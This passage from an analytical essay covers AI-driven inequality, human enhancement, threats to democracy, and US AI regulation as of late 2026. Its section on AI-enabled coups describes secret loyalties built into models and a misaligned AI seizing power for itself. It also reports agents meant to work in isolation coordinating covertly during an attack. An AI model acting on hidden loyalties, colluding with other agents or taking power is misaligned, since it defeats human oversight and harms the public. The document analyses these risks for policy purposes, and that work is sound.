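Trammell and Patel start from the fact that capital is distributed much more unequally than income. The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0, when everyone has the same, to 1, when one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income, 0.75 for wealth and over 0.9 for publicly traded shares. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. The poorer half of the population has about half its wealth in housing, which a robot economy would have little use for. Trammell and Patel suggest that if nearly all income came from capital, the coefficient for income might settle at around 0.95. The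 highest ever recorded for a country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. Inequality could keep rising because rich people tend to save more and can invest in private companies that are closed to small savers. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* summarises a related argument, that founding a company would no longer be a way to get rich once AI was better at that too.

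Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, accepts that capital's share of income could rise a long way but doubts that it would reach 100 per cent. For that to happen, machines would have to replace people perfectly in every task, or keep earning enough to justify building more of them for ever. Rapid progress makes the second condition harder to meet because it makes last year's equipment obsolete. If AI chips lose 30 per cent of their value a year and savers want a 3 per cent return on top, capital keeps growing only if new machines earn more than 33 per cent a year, however many already exist. Otherwise it stops growing, perhaps when its share has reached 70 or 80 per cent. This is a good objection to the prediction that labour's share will fall to zero, but a share of 20 per cent would be only a third of the traditional 60 and would leave people without capital far behind.

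People might also keep paying for human company and attention. Alex Imas, who directs work on the economics of advanced AI at Google DeepMind, described an experiment in the interview with Patel. Participants offered much more for a unique art print if a person had made it than if AI had. When they heard there were 500 copies, they offered a lot less for the human print but no less for the AI one, so they seemed to value a connection with the artist. Imas thinks many jobs could survive for this reason. For example, a doctor could still deliver the diagnosis after AI has done everything else.

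Trammell replied that inventors have kept coming up with new things to buy. A Mongolian centuries ago, unable to foresee them, might have expected people with all the horses, yogurt and yurts they wanted to spend the rest of their money on singers. Trammell added that people who would rather invest than spend will eventually own most of the wealth, and that they can invest it entirely in machines. His reply seems more likely to hold in the long run, but Imas is right that nobody has measured how much extra people would pay to have a human do the work in most jobs.

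### The evidence up to late 2026

According to *A new low for American workers* (Crosby, 2026), labour's share in the United States fell to 52.8 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since records began in 1947. It had been 63.9 per cent in early 2000. These official figures measure labour's share differently from the model above, which starts at 60 per cent.

AI can't have caused most of the decline in US workers' share of national income. EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026) reports that Barr, a Federal Reserve official, dates the decline from 2001. McGeever (2026), in *US workers' share of GDP at an all-time low*, attributes it to workers' weaker bargaining power, technological change and globalisation. Imas points to research suggesting that the share would not have declined if the accounting rules had stayed the same.

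There is even less sign of AI in employment figures. Imas says "you really have to squint" to see any effect in the Yale Budget Lab's research, apart from perhaps slightly slower hiring of junior programmers. Korinek and colleagues also call the effects on the labour market relatively muted so far. They point out that this would be true whether AI's effects were going to stay small or a much larger change had only just begun.

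### Rich and poor countries

For about 75 years, poor countries have on average grown faster than rich ones. They had plenty of underused labour, and imported machines and methods quickly made it more productive. Trammell and Patel expect this catch-up to slow or stop once machines don't need workers, because cheap labour would no longer be a reason to build factories. Each country's income would then depend mainly on how much capital it had at the start. Natural resources can also attract investment, as oil has already brought American data centres to the Gulf states, but they earn only about 5 per cent of the world's income, and foreigners own many of those in poor countries.

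Suppose in the earlier example all the computing power is in one country and all the workers are in another. A 10 per cent levy would raise 94 in the first country and 6 in the second. The workers' country might still gain as a customer, since a cheap AI doctor is most valuable where human doctors are scarce. Its people could live better than before even as they fell further behind people in the first country.

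### Enhancements that only improve a person's rank

Merging with machines would create a different kind of inequality, because people would differ in what they could do as well as in what they owned. How much this mattered would depend on the enhancement. A cure for dementia is just as good for one person if everyone else has it too, but extra height is worth much less if everyone else grows by the same amount. Economists call goods like extra height positional, because their value depends on having more of them than other people.

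When an enhancement is positional, meaning that it helps people by moving them ahead of others, competition can force people to adopt it. Suppose 1,000 candidates apply for 100 places at a medical school, and an implant adds 20 marks to anyone's exam score. The first candidates to get it move up the list. Nobody compels the others to have surgery, but they now need the implant just to get back to where they were, and refusing it means giving up medicine. Once everyone has it, the same 100 people win the places. If the implant costs $20,000, the candidates together spend $20 million and undergo 1,000 brain operations without changing the result.

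Most enhancements would probably be partly positional, meaning that some of their value would come from having an advantage over other people. An implant that made people better doctors would also benefit their patients, so the money spent on it would not all be wasted. One way to judge an enhancement is to ask whether people would still want it if everyone else had it.

About a fifth of Americans told Pew they would want a chip to improve their thinking. If those people got chips and started winning most of the promotions, the pressure to compete might lead many others to get one too, even if they liked the idea no better than before. Professional cyclists faced a similar choice in the 1990s, when some riders who would have preferred a clean sport took the blood-boosting drug EPO because their rivals were using it.

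Workers would feel pressure to get an implant only as long as enhanced people could do something that AI alone could not do as cheaply. After that, on Restrepo's account of wages, an implant would not raise anyone's pay. People might still want one to compete for status or political office, but those who wanted a higher income would do better to buy shares in AI companies.

### Whether falling prices would spread the benefits

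The worry is that early adopters would become a permanent enhanced class, using their advantage to earn more, buy the next upgrade first and widen their lead each time. The owners of AI might also enhance themselves and merge with it until the richest people were hard to tell from their machines, a possibility that Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz examined in 2019 and that Korinek and Lockwood mention in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*. Kurzweil has long argued that only the rich can afford a new technology while it works badly, and that it becomes cheap by the time it works well. Davis (2021) is therefore unfair to him in *Whose Singularity?*, which complains that Kurzweil and other enthusiasts never say who would be allowed to merge.

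Mobile phones support the view that new technologies start out expensive and then become widely affordable. The first handheld model cost about $4,000 in 1984, and roughly four in five people over the age of ten now own a far better one. Even so, only about a quarter of people in the poorest countries use the internet.

The record for medicines is more mixed. When effective combinations of HIV drugs appeared in 1996, they cost more than $10,000 a year per patient. They now cost less than $100 a year in poor countries, and about three-quarters of people with HIV receive treatment. But the price fell because Indian companies made cheap copies, campaigners fought over patents and foreign governments paid for much of the supply, and millions of people died while this was happening. Insulin has been in use since the 1920s, yet the American list price of one common brand rose from $21 a vial in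 the late 1990s to about $275 twenty years later, before its maker cut it sharply in 2023.

Implants fit Kurzweil's pattern worst. Cochlear implants, which let deaf people hear by stimulating the auditory nerve, have been on sale since the 1980s. The device alone still costs about $20,000 or more in many rich countries, and only a small minority of the people who could benefit have one. Neuralink's users received their implants in trials, so there is no market price yet. A brain implant is more like a cochlear implant than a phone because it needs a surgeon and years of support from its maker. Large buyers can bring prices down. In 2024, the Chinese government negotiated a cut of about three-quarters in the price of cochlear implants.

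Even where prices fall, a delay matters more for positional enhancements, whose value depends on how they compare with what others have, than for cures. Someone who gets a cure ten years late has suffered in the meantime but then has the whole benefit. With a positional enhancement, the rich may have moved on to a better one by then. Falling prices would close the gap only if upgrades eventually stopped making much difference. That has largely happened with phones, since a billionaire's phone is much like a student's. It might not happen with minds if Kurzweil is right that people could expand their intelligence a millionfold.

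### How governments could share the gains

Economists have proposed several serious ways to distribute abundance, but UTS's *Do tech billionaires dream of shared abundance?* (2026) argues that people who promise abundance seldom propose any.

Korinek and Lockwood would begin with taxes on consumption, including the AI services that households buy. These discourage investment less than a tax on the chips and robots that businesses use. But a consumption tax applies only to what people spend. If the owners in the earlier example reinvested 800 of their 940, total consumption would be 200, and a 10 per cent tax on it would raise 20 instead of 100. If AI or its owners began reinvesting almost everything, Korinek and Lockwood would tax AI's capital directly. In their simplest model, the best rate depends only on how impatient people are, and is about 4 per cent a year. A higher rate would give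 people more now but slow the growth of that capital.

Trammell and Patel want a progressive worldwide tax on capital, with especially high rates on large inheritances. Albrecht objects that savers would invest less, which would mean fewer machines and lower wages. He is probably right while most people live mainly on wages. But if wages made up only 60 of a total income of 1,000, a tax that halved them would lose workers 30. If the tax raised 100 and the government shared that out, workers would still be better off.

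Governments would find it harder to stop capital from leaving. Investors can move it by building the next data centre in another country. Trammell and Patel calculate that with a 5 per cent return, an investor who started with equal amounts in two countries would take about a decade to have twice as much in the one with lower taxes. With a 100 per cent return, it would take no more than a year. Governments can pressure today's tax havens because the havens have small economies, but a haven full of robots might outgrow the countries trying to punish it.

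Public ownership avoids some of these problems. A government fund that bought shares in AI companies now would grow if AI transformed the economy and earn an ordinary return if it didn't, so it would work like insurance. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from an oil fund since 1982. The difficulty is choosing what to buy. Patel asked what would happen if a fund backed Anthropic but an unknown robotics company then took over the market. A fund that bought a little of everything would be safer but harder to build, because privately held companies hold 19 per cent of American corporate capital, up from 8 per cent in 2000, and include many of the fastest-growing firms.

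The government could also give people shares of their own. Imas prefers this to a regular payment, because people who live on a payment depend on whoever is in power. But in an economy without wages, someone who sold their shares might never earn enough to buy them back. Trammell and Patel suggest that governments might have to limit how fast people can spend their capital.

The obvious remedy for enhancements is subsidised access. This suits enhancements that are good for everyone, as long as the subsidy also covers maintenance and replacement, but it works much less well for positional ones. If a government bought the exam implant for all 1,000 candidates, poor candidates would no longer lose out, but the public would spend $20 million and the ranking would be the same as without the implants. The government would do better to ban the implant from the exam or pay for more places at medical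 schools. Subsidies across borders would be harder still to arrange. Rich countries have paid for HIV drugs in poor ones, but they would have much less reason to pay for an enhancement that helped foreign workers compete with their own.

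## Who would hold power and who would be governed

Governments can share the gains from AI only if the people who run them want to. Rulers have long had a practical reason to care what the public wants, because they need people to pay taxes, fight and carry out orders. AI could remove that reason, suddenly or over decades. Merging and uploading would raise further problems, because some citizens might become far more intelligent than others, and some might be able to copy themselves.

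### How AI could help someone seize power

In August 1991, a group of Soviet leaders tried to take power from Mikhail Gorbachev. The security service's elite Alpha Group refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within days. Anyone who gives an illegal order risks a refusal like this. If the order has to pass through 20 people, each with an independent 90 per cent chance of obeying, the chance that all obey is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 per cent. Twenty copies of one AI model would probably all obey or all refuse, so the result would depend on the model's training.

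Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could free a small group, or even one person, from needing other people's cooperation. It could happen in several ways:

- A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are openly loyal to that leader.
- Someone inside an AI company could build a secret loyalty into a model that the army or the government later adopts.
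- A few executives or officials could keep for themselves an AI that is far better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking or designing weapons.

Chan and colleagues argue that exclusive access would be dangerous because checks on power, whether between states or between branches of government, work only while nobody can vastly outmanoeuvre everybody else. Someone with secret access to a superhuman AI might use it to win over key decision-makers. A state might turn a small military lead into a decisive one, and rivals who saw this coming might attack first.

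Those rivals would probably have good AI too. Chan and colleagues accept that the spread of AI could help preserve checks on power, and they cite an Epoch AI estimate that openly available models are only four months behind the best closed ones. But a burst of rapid progress would make even a short lead much more valuable, and the lead could be longer than four months if a company kept its best models secret. However, a plotter with better AI would still need soldiers until robots could replace them. Soldiers can refuse orders, so the danger grows as armies automate.

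A plotter would also have to trust the AI. One participant in the online discussion of *AI-Enabled Coups* points out that plotters could not easily use people to keep the AI in check while it seized power for them, so a misaligned AI could very easily take power for itself. Chan and colleagues report that in the attack on Hugging Face, roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation coordinated through a makeshift message board. The risk of losing control of the AI might deter a cautious dictator, but someone who feared that a rival was about to strike might take it anyway.

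### How people could lose influence without a coup

People could also lose power without anybody seizing it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. These systems also depend on human work and thought, so they eventually break down if they fail to meet people's basic needs. If AI did the work, that dependence would disappear. Deliberate steering would then weaken too, because a strike achieves little when the employer doesn't need the strikers.

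States depend on their citizens for tax revenue, which gives them a reason to educate people and keep them productive. They also depend on police and soldiers, who come from the population and can refuse to fire on it, and on officials and judges, who use their own judgement when they apply the law. If AI produced most of the wealth, guarded the government and administered the law, a state could ignore its citizens with little harm to itself. Elections might continue, but politicians would ask AI which laws to pass and how to write them. Companies and governments that insisted on human decisions would fall behind those that relied on AI. Citizens could lose their influence in this way even if every AI did exactly what its user asked.

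Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, compare this future with countries rich in oil or minerals, whose rulers can neglect their citizens because their revenue doesn't come from taxing people's work. They call the same loss of incentive, once AI does the work, the "intelligence curse". They expect it to begin inside large companies, which would first stop hiring beginners and then replace managers, until some boards decided that even the chief executive was slowing things down. Vinge had already noted the political danger in 1993, repeating the engineer Eric Drexler's remark that governments might decide "they no longer need citizens".

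The comparison with oil is imperfect. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it still is one. The political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo tracked countries over long periods and reported in 2011 that oil and minerals did not generally make them more authoritarian. Rights also don't depend only on being economically needed. Enslaved people were indispensable to the economy of the American South and had no rights, while pensioners do little paid work and vote in large numbers. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that younger workers protect pensioners because they expect to grow old themselves. That is plausible, and it suggests that people who have lost their economic importance need allies who still have some.

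Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, works out how much importance would be enough. In Mohseni's model, people and AI bargain over a fixed stock of resources. An AI that cares nothing for people will leave them better off than they were before AI only if

D + C > N

D is the fraction of the AI's output that depends on human cooperation. C is the damage people could do if bargaining failed, as a fraction of what the AI could produce. N is the share of resources people need to live as well as they did before.

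Suppose N is 10 per cent. If D is 30 per cent, the AI gains by giving people what they need. If D falls to 5 per cent, a good deal is still possible as long as people could do damage worth 8 per cent of the AI's output. But if that output grows tenfold and the damage people can do doesn't, C falls to 0.8 per cent and the AI has no reason to offer such a deal. Better technology would reduce N, since people could live well on less, but this would not help once D and C had reached zero. Such an AI might still leave people alone if it wanted nothing they had, though Mohseni thinks an AI with unlimited goals would want their land and energy.

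The same reasoning applies if AI remains an obedient tool, except that the people who control it take its place in the bargain. Everyone else has to hope that those people care about them. Mohseni also shows that any bargaining power belongs to particular people, not to humanity as a whole. A small group that controlled the supply of chips could demand good terms for itself, but millions of interchangeable workers could not, however much AI depended on their combined work.

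The state might support people whom the economy no longer needed, but Kulveit and colleagues think those people could then depend on the state, as Imas feared, while the state no longer needed them either. Companies that had grown rich from AI could also use their money to shape laws and public opinion, as tobacco companies did for decades.

*How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes placing AI agents inside legal companies with human owners. It answers the fear of disempowerment by pointing out that people would keep the power to vote and to regulate AI. This is a good answer for the early years, but later it would depend on whether anyone still carried out what voters decided. Mohseni similarly argues that if AI enforces the laws that protect people, their safety depends on that AI's values.

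Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that stories of gradual decline leave out resistance. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. American screenwriters have already gone on strike for limits on AI. Many of the workers AI threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than the machine-breakers were. Jedlička also doubts that countries with very different institutions would all slide towards the same permanent loss of power. The greatest upheaval, which Jedlička calls a "social singularity", might come before superintelligence, as people who expect it fight over what to do.

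Resistance seems likely, but it would have to come early. The machine-breakers had little lasting success even though employers still needed workers. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI surveillance to help governments stop unrest before it threatens them. Differences between countries would help only if those that kept people in charge could compete with those that didn't.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) offers a sensible test of when the loss becomes permanent. People must have lost any real influence over the direction of society and have no realistic way to regain it. By this standard, a minister who relies on AI for everything hasn't lost power for good if she can still switch to another adviser and voters can still remove her. A country whose last competent human officials retired twenty years ago might be unable to recover.

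### Rule by algorithms

Governments could lose legitimacy by using AI even if it made them more efficient. In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), the philosopher John Danaher calls rule by algorithms "algocracy". He argues that a good outcome isn't enough to make a public decision legitimate, and that the people it affects must also be able to take part in it and understand it. If an algorithm refuses a prisoner parole for reasons nobody can follow, the prisoner can't challenge them, even if the algorithm predicts crimes better than any judge.

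Defenders of algorithms can reply that judges and officials don't always know their own reasons, and that an AI might explain its decisions more patiently than a ministry does. But an explanation is useful only if it gives the real reasons for the decision, and a persuasive AI could convincingly explain almost anything. Danaher also doubts that people could keep up by enhancing their minds or by working with their own algorithms. If only some citizens did so, the others would have to trust them about what the government was doing.

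A related danger is the one Vinge saw in using software to run political meetings, that it would strengthen whoever made the rules. The order of votes shows how this could happen. Suppose that three groups of equal size in a parliament rank three plans as follows:

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Two groups prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. If the parliament first chooses between A and B, A wins and then loses to C. If it starts with B and C, B wins and then loses to A. If it starts with A and C, C wins and then loses to B. Whoever sets the order can therefore get any of the three results while counting every vote honestly.

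A human chair could use the same trick, but the other members know the chair's politics and can object, whereas they might assume a program is neutral. If the program also summarised the proposals and decided who spoke next, its designers would have many more ways to influence the result, most of them hard to notice.

### Citizens with unequal minds

Democracies give a brilliant physicist and a slow learner the same liberties, but they restrict the liberties of some people with severe intellectual disabilities to protect them. In a 2009 essay, *Paternalism in the Age of Cognitive Enhancement*, the philosopher Daniel Wikler asks whether equal civil liberties depend on roughly equal mental ability. If people of normal intelligence may overrule those who cannot manage their own affairs, people who are much more intelligent might claim the same right over everyone whose intelligence is normal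 today.

One answer is that liberty requires only enough competence to run one's own life, and that extra intelligence brings no extra rights. But Wikler points out that the competence a person needs depends on how difficult society makes life. People write contracts and tax forms for others like themselves, so if enhanced people became the majority, they might make these much more complicated. If an ordinary mortgage had 4,000 clauses, which an enhanced buyer could read in a minute, an unenhanced buyer might need a guardian, even though their mind was no worse than before.

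Enhanced people might also claim higher moral status than others, a claim Allen Buchanan rejects in *Moral Status and Human Enhancement* (2009). He argues that moral status depends on a threshold, the ability to act on reasons and answer for what one does. Everyone who meets it is a person and has the same basic claim to respect. People already differ widely in how well they reason without differing in moral status, so an implant that made someone cleverer would not raise that person's status.

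Critics can reply that if one threshold separates people from mice, another might separate enhanced people from the rest, and those below it might be unable to understand what they lacked. Buchanan answers that it is hard even to say what new capacity could give someone a higher status, rather than just more of the capacities persons already have. His answer puts the burden of proof on anyone who claims to have crossed a second threshold, though it doesn't prove that none exists.

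Buchanan's argument doesn't fully answer Wikler's question, because equal moral status doesn't always bring equal legal rights. Most people think a six-year-old matters as much as an adult, yet a six-year-old can't vote or sign a lease. An enhanced majority could sincerely believe that everyone has equal moral status and still give unenhanced adults only the legal rights of children.

The case for an equal vote doesn't depend on equal intelligence, though. People vote partly to defend their own interests, and a brilliant ruler may understand those interests perfectly without caring about them. Unenhanced citizens would have a strong claim to vote and to live under laws they could follow, even though they would have no right to perform brain surgery. Keeping the law simple enough for them would be somewhat less efficient for enhanced citizens, just as wheelchair ramps cost builders some money.

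At first, enhanced people would probably be a minority, and frightened voters might restrict their rights, for example by barring them from office. Buchanan's threshold protects them as well. Vinge recalls Good's rule that you should treat your inferiors as you would like your superiors to treat you, which could appeal to both groups. Enhanced people have a reason to be kind under this rule if someone with a newer implant is likely to overtake them, but much less reason if they expect to stay at the top.

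### Voters who can copy themselves

*AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) imagines an AI called Emma, whose mind is much like an ordinary adult's. She has to live under society's rules but cannot vote or own property, and the company that made her doesn't let her develop political opinions in case they annoy customers. If Emma has interests of her own, it is hard to justify giving her no say. An upload of a human citizen would have an even stronger claim to a say, at least if it were the same person, because that person already had a vote.

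Giving one digital mind a vote would cause little trouble, but digital minds could multiply as fast as somebody supplied them with computers. If a society gave every copy a vote and didn't limit copying, power would go to whoever copied themselves fastest. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom examine the consequences of such copying in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021).

Suppose a town with 1,000 biological voters and ten uploads votes on whether to tax computing power. The uploads all oppose the tax.

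| Rule | For the tax | Against the tax | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No copying | 510 | 490 + 10 = 500 | Passes |
| Each upload makes nine copies, and every copy votes | 510 | 490 + 100 = 590 | Fails |
| Each upload makes nine copies, and they share one vote | 510 | 490 + 10 = 500 | Passes |

Larger electorates would be only slightly safer. In a country with 50 million voters, an upload that doubled its numbers every day would have about 67 million copies after 26 days and could outvote everyone else. The cost of running copies would limit this, but it would also give rich uploads an advantage. If it cost $20 to run a copy on polling day, a rich upload could buy a million votes for $20 million.

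Making copies share one vote removes the advantage of copying oneself, but it becomes unfair over time. Ten copies start out almost identical, but after twenty years of separate lives they are different people with different interests, and each still has a tenth of a vote. A waiting period before each copy could vote, like the eighteen years for children, would stop anyone from gaining votes by making copies just before an election. It would have to count calendar years, because an upload that ran 100 times as fast as a brain would live through eighteen years in about 66 days. But it would only postpone the problem, because all the copies would eventually be able to vote.

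A government could limit copying instead. That would preserve one person, one vote, but few people would accept a similar limit on having children, and inspectors would need access to computers everywhere. It could also have biological and digital citizens elect separate chambers and require both chambers to agree. This would protect each group from the other, but if uploads outnumbered biological people a thousand to one, each upload's vote would count for a thousandth as much as a biological person's. The best compromise may be for copies to start with a shared vote and slowly gain full votes as their lives diverge, with a yearly limit on how many do.

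Copying would complicate other rights besides voting. If the state paid every citizen $10,000 a year, an upload and its nine copies could claim $100,000 between them. If copies had no right to life, somebody could create a thousand of them for a week's work and then delete them. If they did have that right, whoever made a copy might have to pay for its computer indefinitely. Merging would cause the opposite problem, because two people who joined their minds completely would have to give up one of their votes, or the merged mind would have two.

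### Who may choose for everyone

A few people have less right to make a decision alone the more people it affects and the harder it is to reverse. Working with an AI is mostly a private choice that a person can reverse. Getting an implant is also a private choice, although it may put pressure on other people to get one. Creating superintelligence would affect everyone, including those who opposed it, and perhaps nobody could undo it.

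AI companies know the most about the technology, but buying their products does not authorise them to change how the world is governed. An elected government has more authority, but only from its own voters; Americans, for example, make up about 4 per cent of the world's population. Requiring everyone's consent would not work either, because any one person could block a decision. Digital minds that don't exist yet can't be asked, though some of them would live with the result longer than anyone else.

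Preventing superintelligence is also a choice made for everyone, and much of the harm would fall on people whose illnesses it might have cured. But a later generation could reverse that choice, which makes it easier to justify without full agreement. Parliaments in many countries could debate it, or assemblies of citizens chosen by lot could advise them. Such a process would leave some people out, but it would be far more legitimate than a decision by a company's board.

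Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could require wider consultation before letting companies expand automated AI research. They also warn that a government with the power to slow research might hold back every company except its favourite. This would help someone carry out the kind of takeover that the power was meant to prevent. Sharing the power among several countries would make it harder to abuse, but those countries would take longer to act.

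Timing matters as much as who takes part. Mohseni points out that a party that expects to grow stronger can't credibly promise to keep today's terms, since nothing will hold it to them later. If AI companies or their governments promise everyone a share of power, people need ways to enforce that promise, and they can insist on those ways only while they can still stop the work on AI.

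## Laws and proposals for controlling either future

So far, the law gives people few ways to enforce promises about AI. As of December 2026, no American or European law limits how fast a company may let AI improve itself. Several laws already apply to merging humans with machines, but most of them deal with data from the brain rather than with what a device does to the brain.

### Three priorities for governments

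Chan and colleagues argue that governments must prepare before an intelligence explosion begins, because AI would then advance faster than anyone could pass laws. They first propose ways for governments to see what AI companies are doing, since companies use their newest models internally before selling them. Companies would report how much of their research AI does, how quickly their software is becoming more efficient, and how they supervise the AI. Figures on spending would help researchers estimate r, a number that indicates whether progress would keep accelerating. Governments could also place inspectors inside the companies, as American regulators do at nuclear plants and large banks.

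The second priority is being able to slow or steer an explosion. A government might limit how fast capabilities rise, pause particular jobs in a data centre, or require companies to run risky systems on networks with no outside connection. It could use prizes and tax breaks to draw research towards safety or neglected diseases. To avoid a war, countries could share incident reports and state in advance whether they would try to stop a rival from expanding automated research.

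Finally, society needs to adapt. Chan and colleagues want emergency plans for mass unemployment, international crises and loss of control, and rules that make governments' AI obey the law. They also want citizens' groups to have AI good enough to detect abuses by officials. Work on defences against engineered diseases needs to start early. AI can speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture and inject vaccines.

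Reporting is the least drastic of these measures, and a limit on speed would depend on it. But nobody can measure speed reliably enough for a court. If the law barred companies from more than doubling their pace, METR's estimates for Anthropic, which range from 1.1 to 2.9 times, would not settle whether Anthropic had complied.

### From a pause to a speed limit

In June 2026, Anthropic argued that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause the most advanced AI development. Under its conditions, several well-funded developers in more than one country would have to stop on the same terms, and each would need to verify that the others had stopped. They would also have to agree on what triggers a pause, what ends it and who settles disputes. Anthropic expected to join such a pause, but thought that stopping alone would mainly change who was in the lead.

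The company admitted that verification would be hard. A training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo, and whoever cheats may take the lead. Past arms-control agreements took decades to build.

Many critics questioned Anthropic's motives. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*, noted that in February the company had dropped a pledge never to train a model without first guaranteeing adequate safety measures. The AI researcher Gary Marcus, quoted in Outlook Business' *Anthropic says AI can build itself asks rivals to slow down*, said the company wanted people to discuss an option it did not plan to take. David Sacks, a former adviser to Trump, complained that Anthropic was asking the government "to save us from... you".

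Anthropic's motives don't settle whether a verified pause would work. Goldstein (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, makes the more substantial criticism that the proposal never mentions China, without which a global pause isn't possible. Goldstein also thinks a pause would require monitoring the supply of chips. That may be the best way to deal with hidden training runs, because a few companies make nearly all the advanced chips. Anthropic's conditional promise requires nothing of it until somebody builds such a monitoring system.

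Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since moved towards slowing AI development without stopping it. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for slower gains in capability so that safety work could keep up. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Amodei proposed laws on risk assessment, outside testing, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on self-improvement, and safety thresholds that companies must meet before advancing further. Zvi Mowshowitz asks in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* whether Amodei would support an indefinite pause that bound everyone. The June statement supports only a temporary one, and the November essay leaves the question open.

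The speed limit on AI self-improvement would legally require developers to wait between finishing a model and using it to build a more capable one. Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait, and its policy head for Asia, Michael Sellitto, told a conference that a legal limit would need some means of verification (Rediff's *Why Anthropic Wants A 'Speed Limit' On AI's Self-Improvement*, 2026).

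Suppose that each model must be finished before it can help train the next. The wait then limits the number of generations in a year as follows:

| Compulsory wait | Training takes 90 days | Training takes almost no time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.1 | No limit |
| 14 days | 3.5 | 26 |
| 60 days | 2.4 | 6.1 |
| 90 days | 2.0 | 4.1 |

Anthropic's two-week wait would make little difference today, but any fixed wait would matter more as training got faster. It would also rule out the infinite growth in Ord's equations, which requires generation times to shrink towards zero, but it wouldn't limit how much each generation improves. A company could also keep upgrading one model after its initial training without calling it new, so the law would have to define when an upgrade counts as a successor.

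### Voluntary rules in Washington

President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, and with Elon Musk. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes the accord as voluntary and mostly about measures such as internal and external safety auditors. The White House has since given developers until 31 December to hire external auditors, but missing the deadline would not be illegal. Trump's executive order of 2 June, which lets developers show the government new models up to 30 days early, also rules out compulsory licensing, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

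OpenAI's experience shows both the value and the weakness of voluntary rules. In November it signed agreements with four respected outside assessors, one of which, Apollo Research, will have six people inside the company for four months. Apollo will publish its findings, and OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information but not results that are merely unfavourable. But in September Altman had promised evaluators the same access as employees, and thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* argues that the agreements fall short of that. Nobody can make him keep that promise. In a letter to senators published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), a coalition wrote that such commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to".

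### What the bills in Congress would do

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three serious proposals in Congress for binding rules. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the loosest, with no binding federal safety standards.

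The strongest proposal is the SAFE AI Act (Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Act). Its sponsors, two Democrats and a Republican, published an outline in November and a discussion draft on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service. The bill would put government evaluators inside companies to test models before internal use as well as before release. Testing before internal use matters because a company can use a model it never sells to build that model's successor. According to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), the bill would also impose civil penalties and leave states free to pass stronger laws.

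The draft also deals more directly with runaway progress than any other bill. It would let the Commerce Department's AI standards centre impose "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" on companies, or limit development inputs such as computing power. The centre could also require meaningful human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

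The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the rest of the bill would not take effect until 18 months after it became law. If Congress passed it in June 2027, the limits could begin in December 2028, nine months after OpenAI hopes to have an automated researcher. Sellitto thinks models could train their successors without human oversight as early as 2027.

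The regulator might also lack independence. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that staff at the Commerce Department's centre were informally answering to a White House office. That would make it easier for a president to favour one company over the others.

Other bills differ widely. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to outlaw superintelligence permanently. Anthropic's draft, reported in October, would let a judge halt a model at the Commerce Department's request only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control. Rapid self-improvement alone would not be enough, so the draft would do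 little to stop an intelligence explosion before it became dangerous. It would also have overridden some state laws, whereas Amodei's November essay argues that federal law should mainly set a minimum.

None of these bills has passed. Democrats will control Congress from January, but sponsors will have to reintroduce the bills, and Trump has opposed anything that might hold the industry back. Even the SAFE AI Act would do nothing about a safe model that moved most of a country's income to its owners. Addressing that would take different laws, such as the taxes on capital that economists have proposed.

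### Binding rules in the states and Europe

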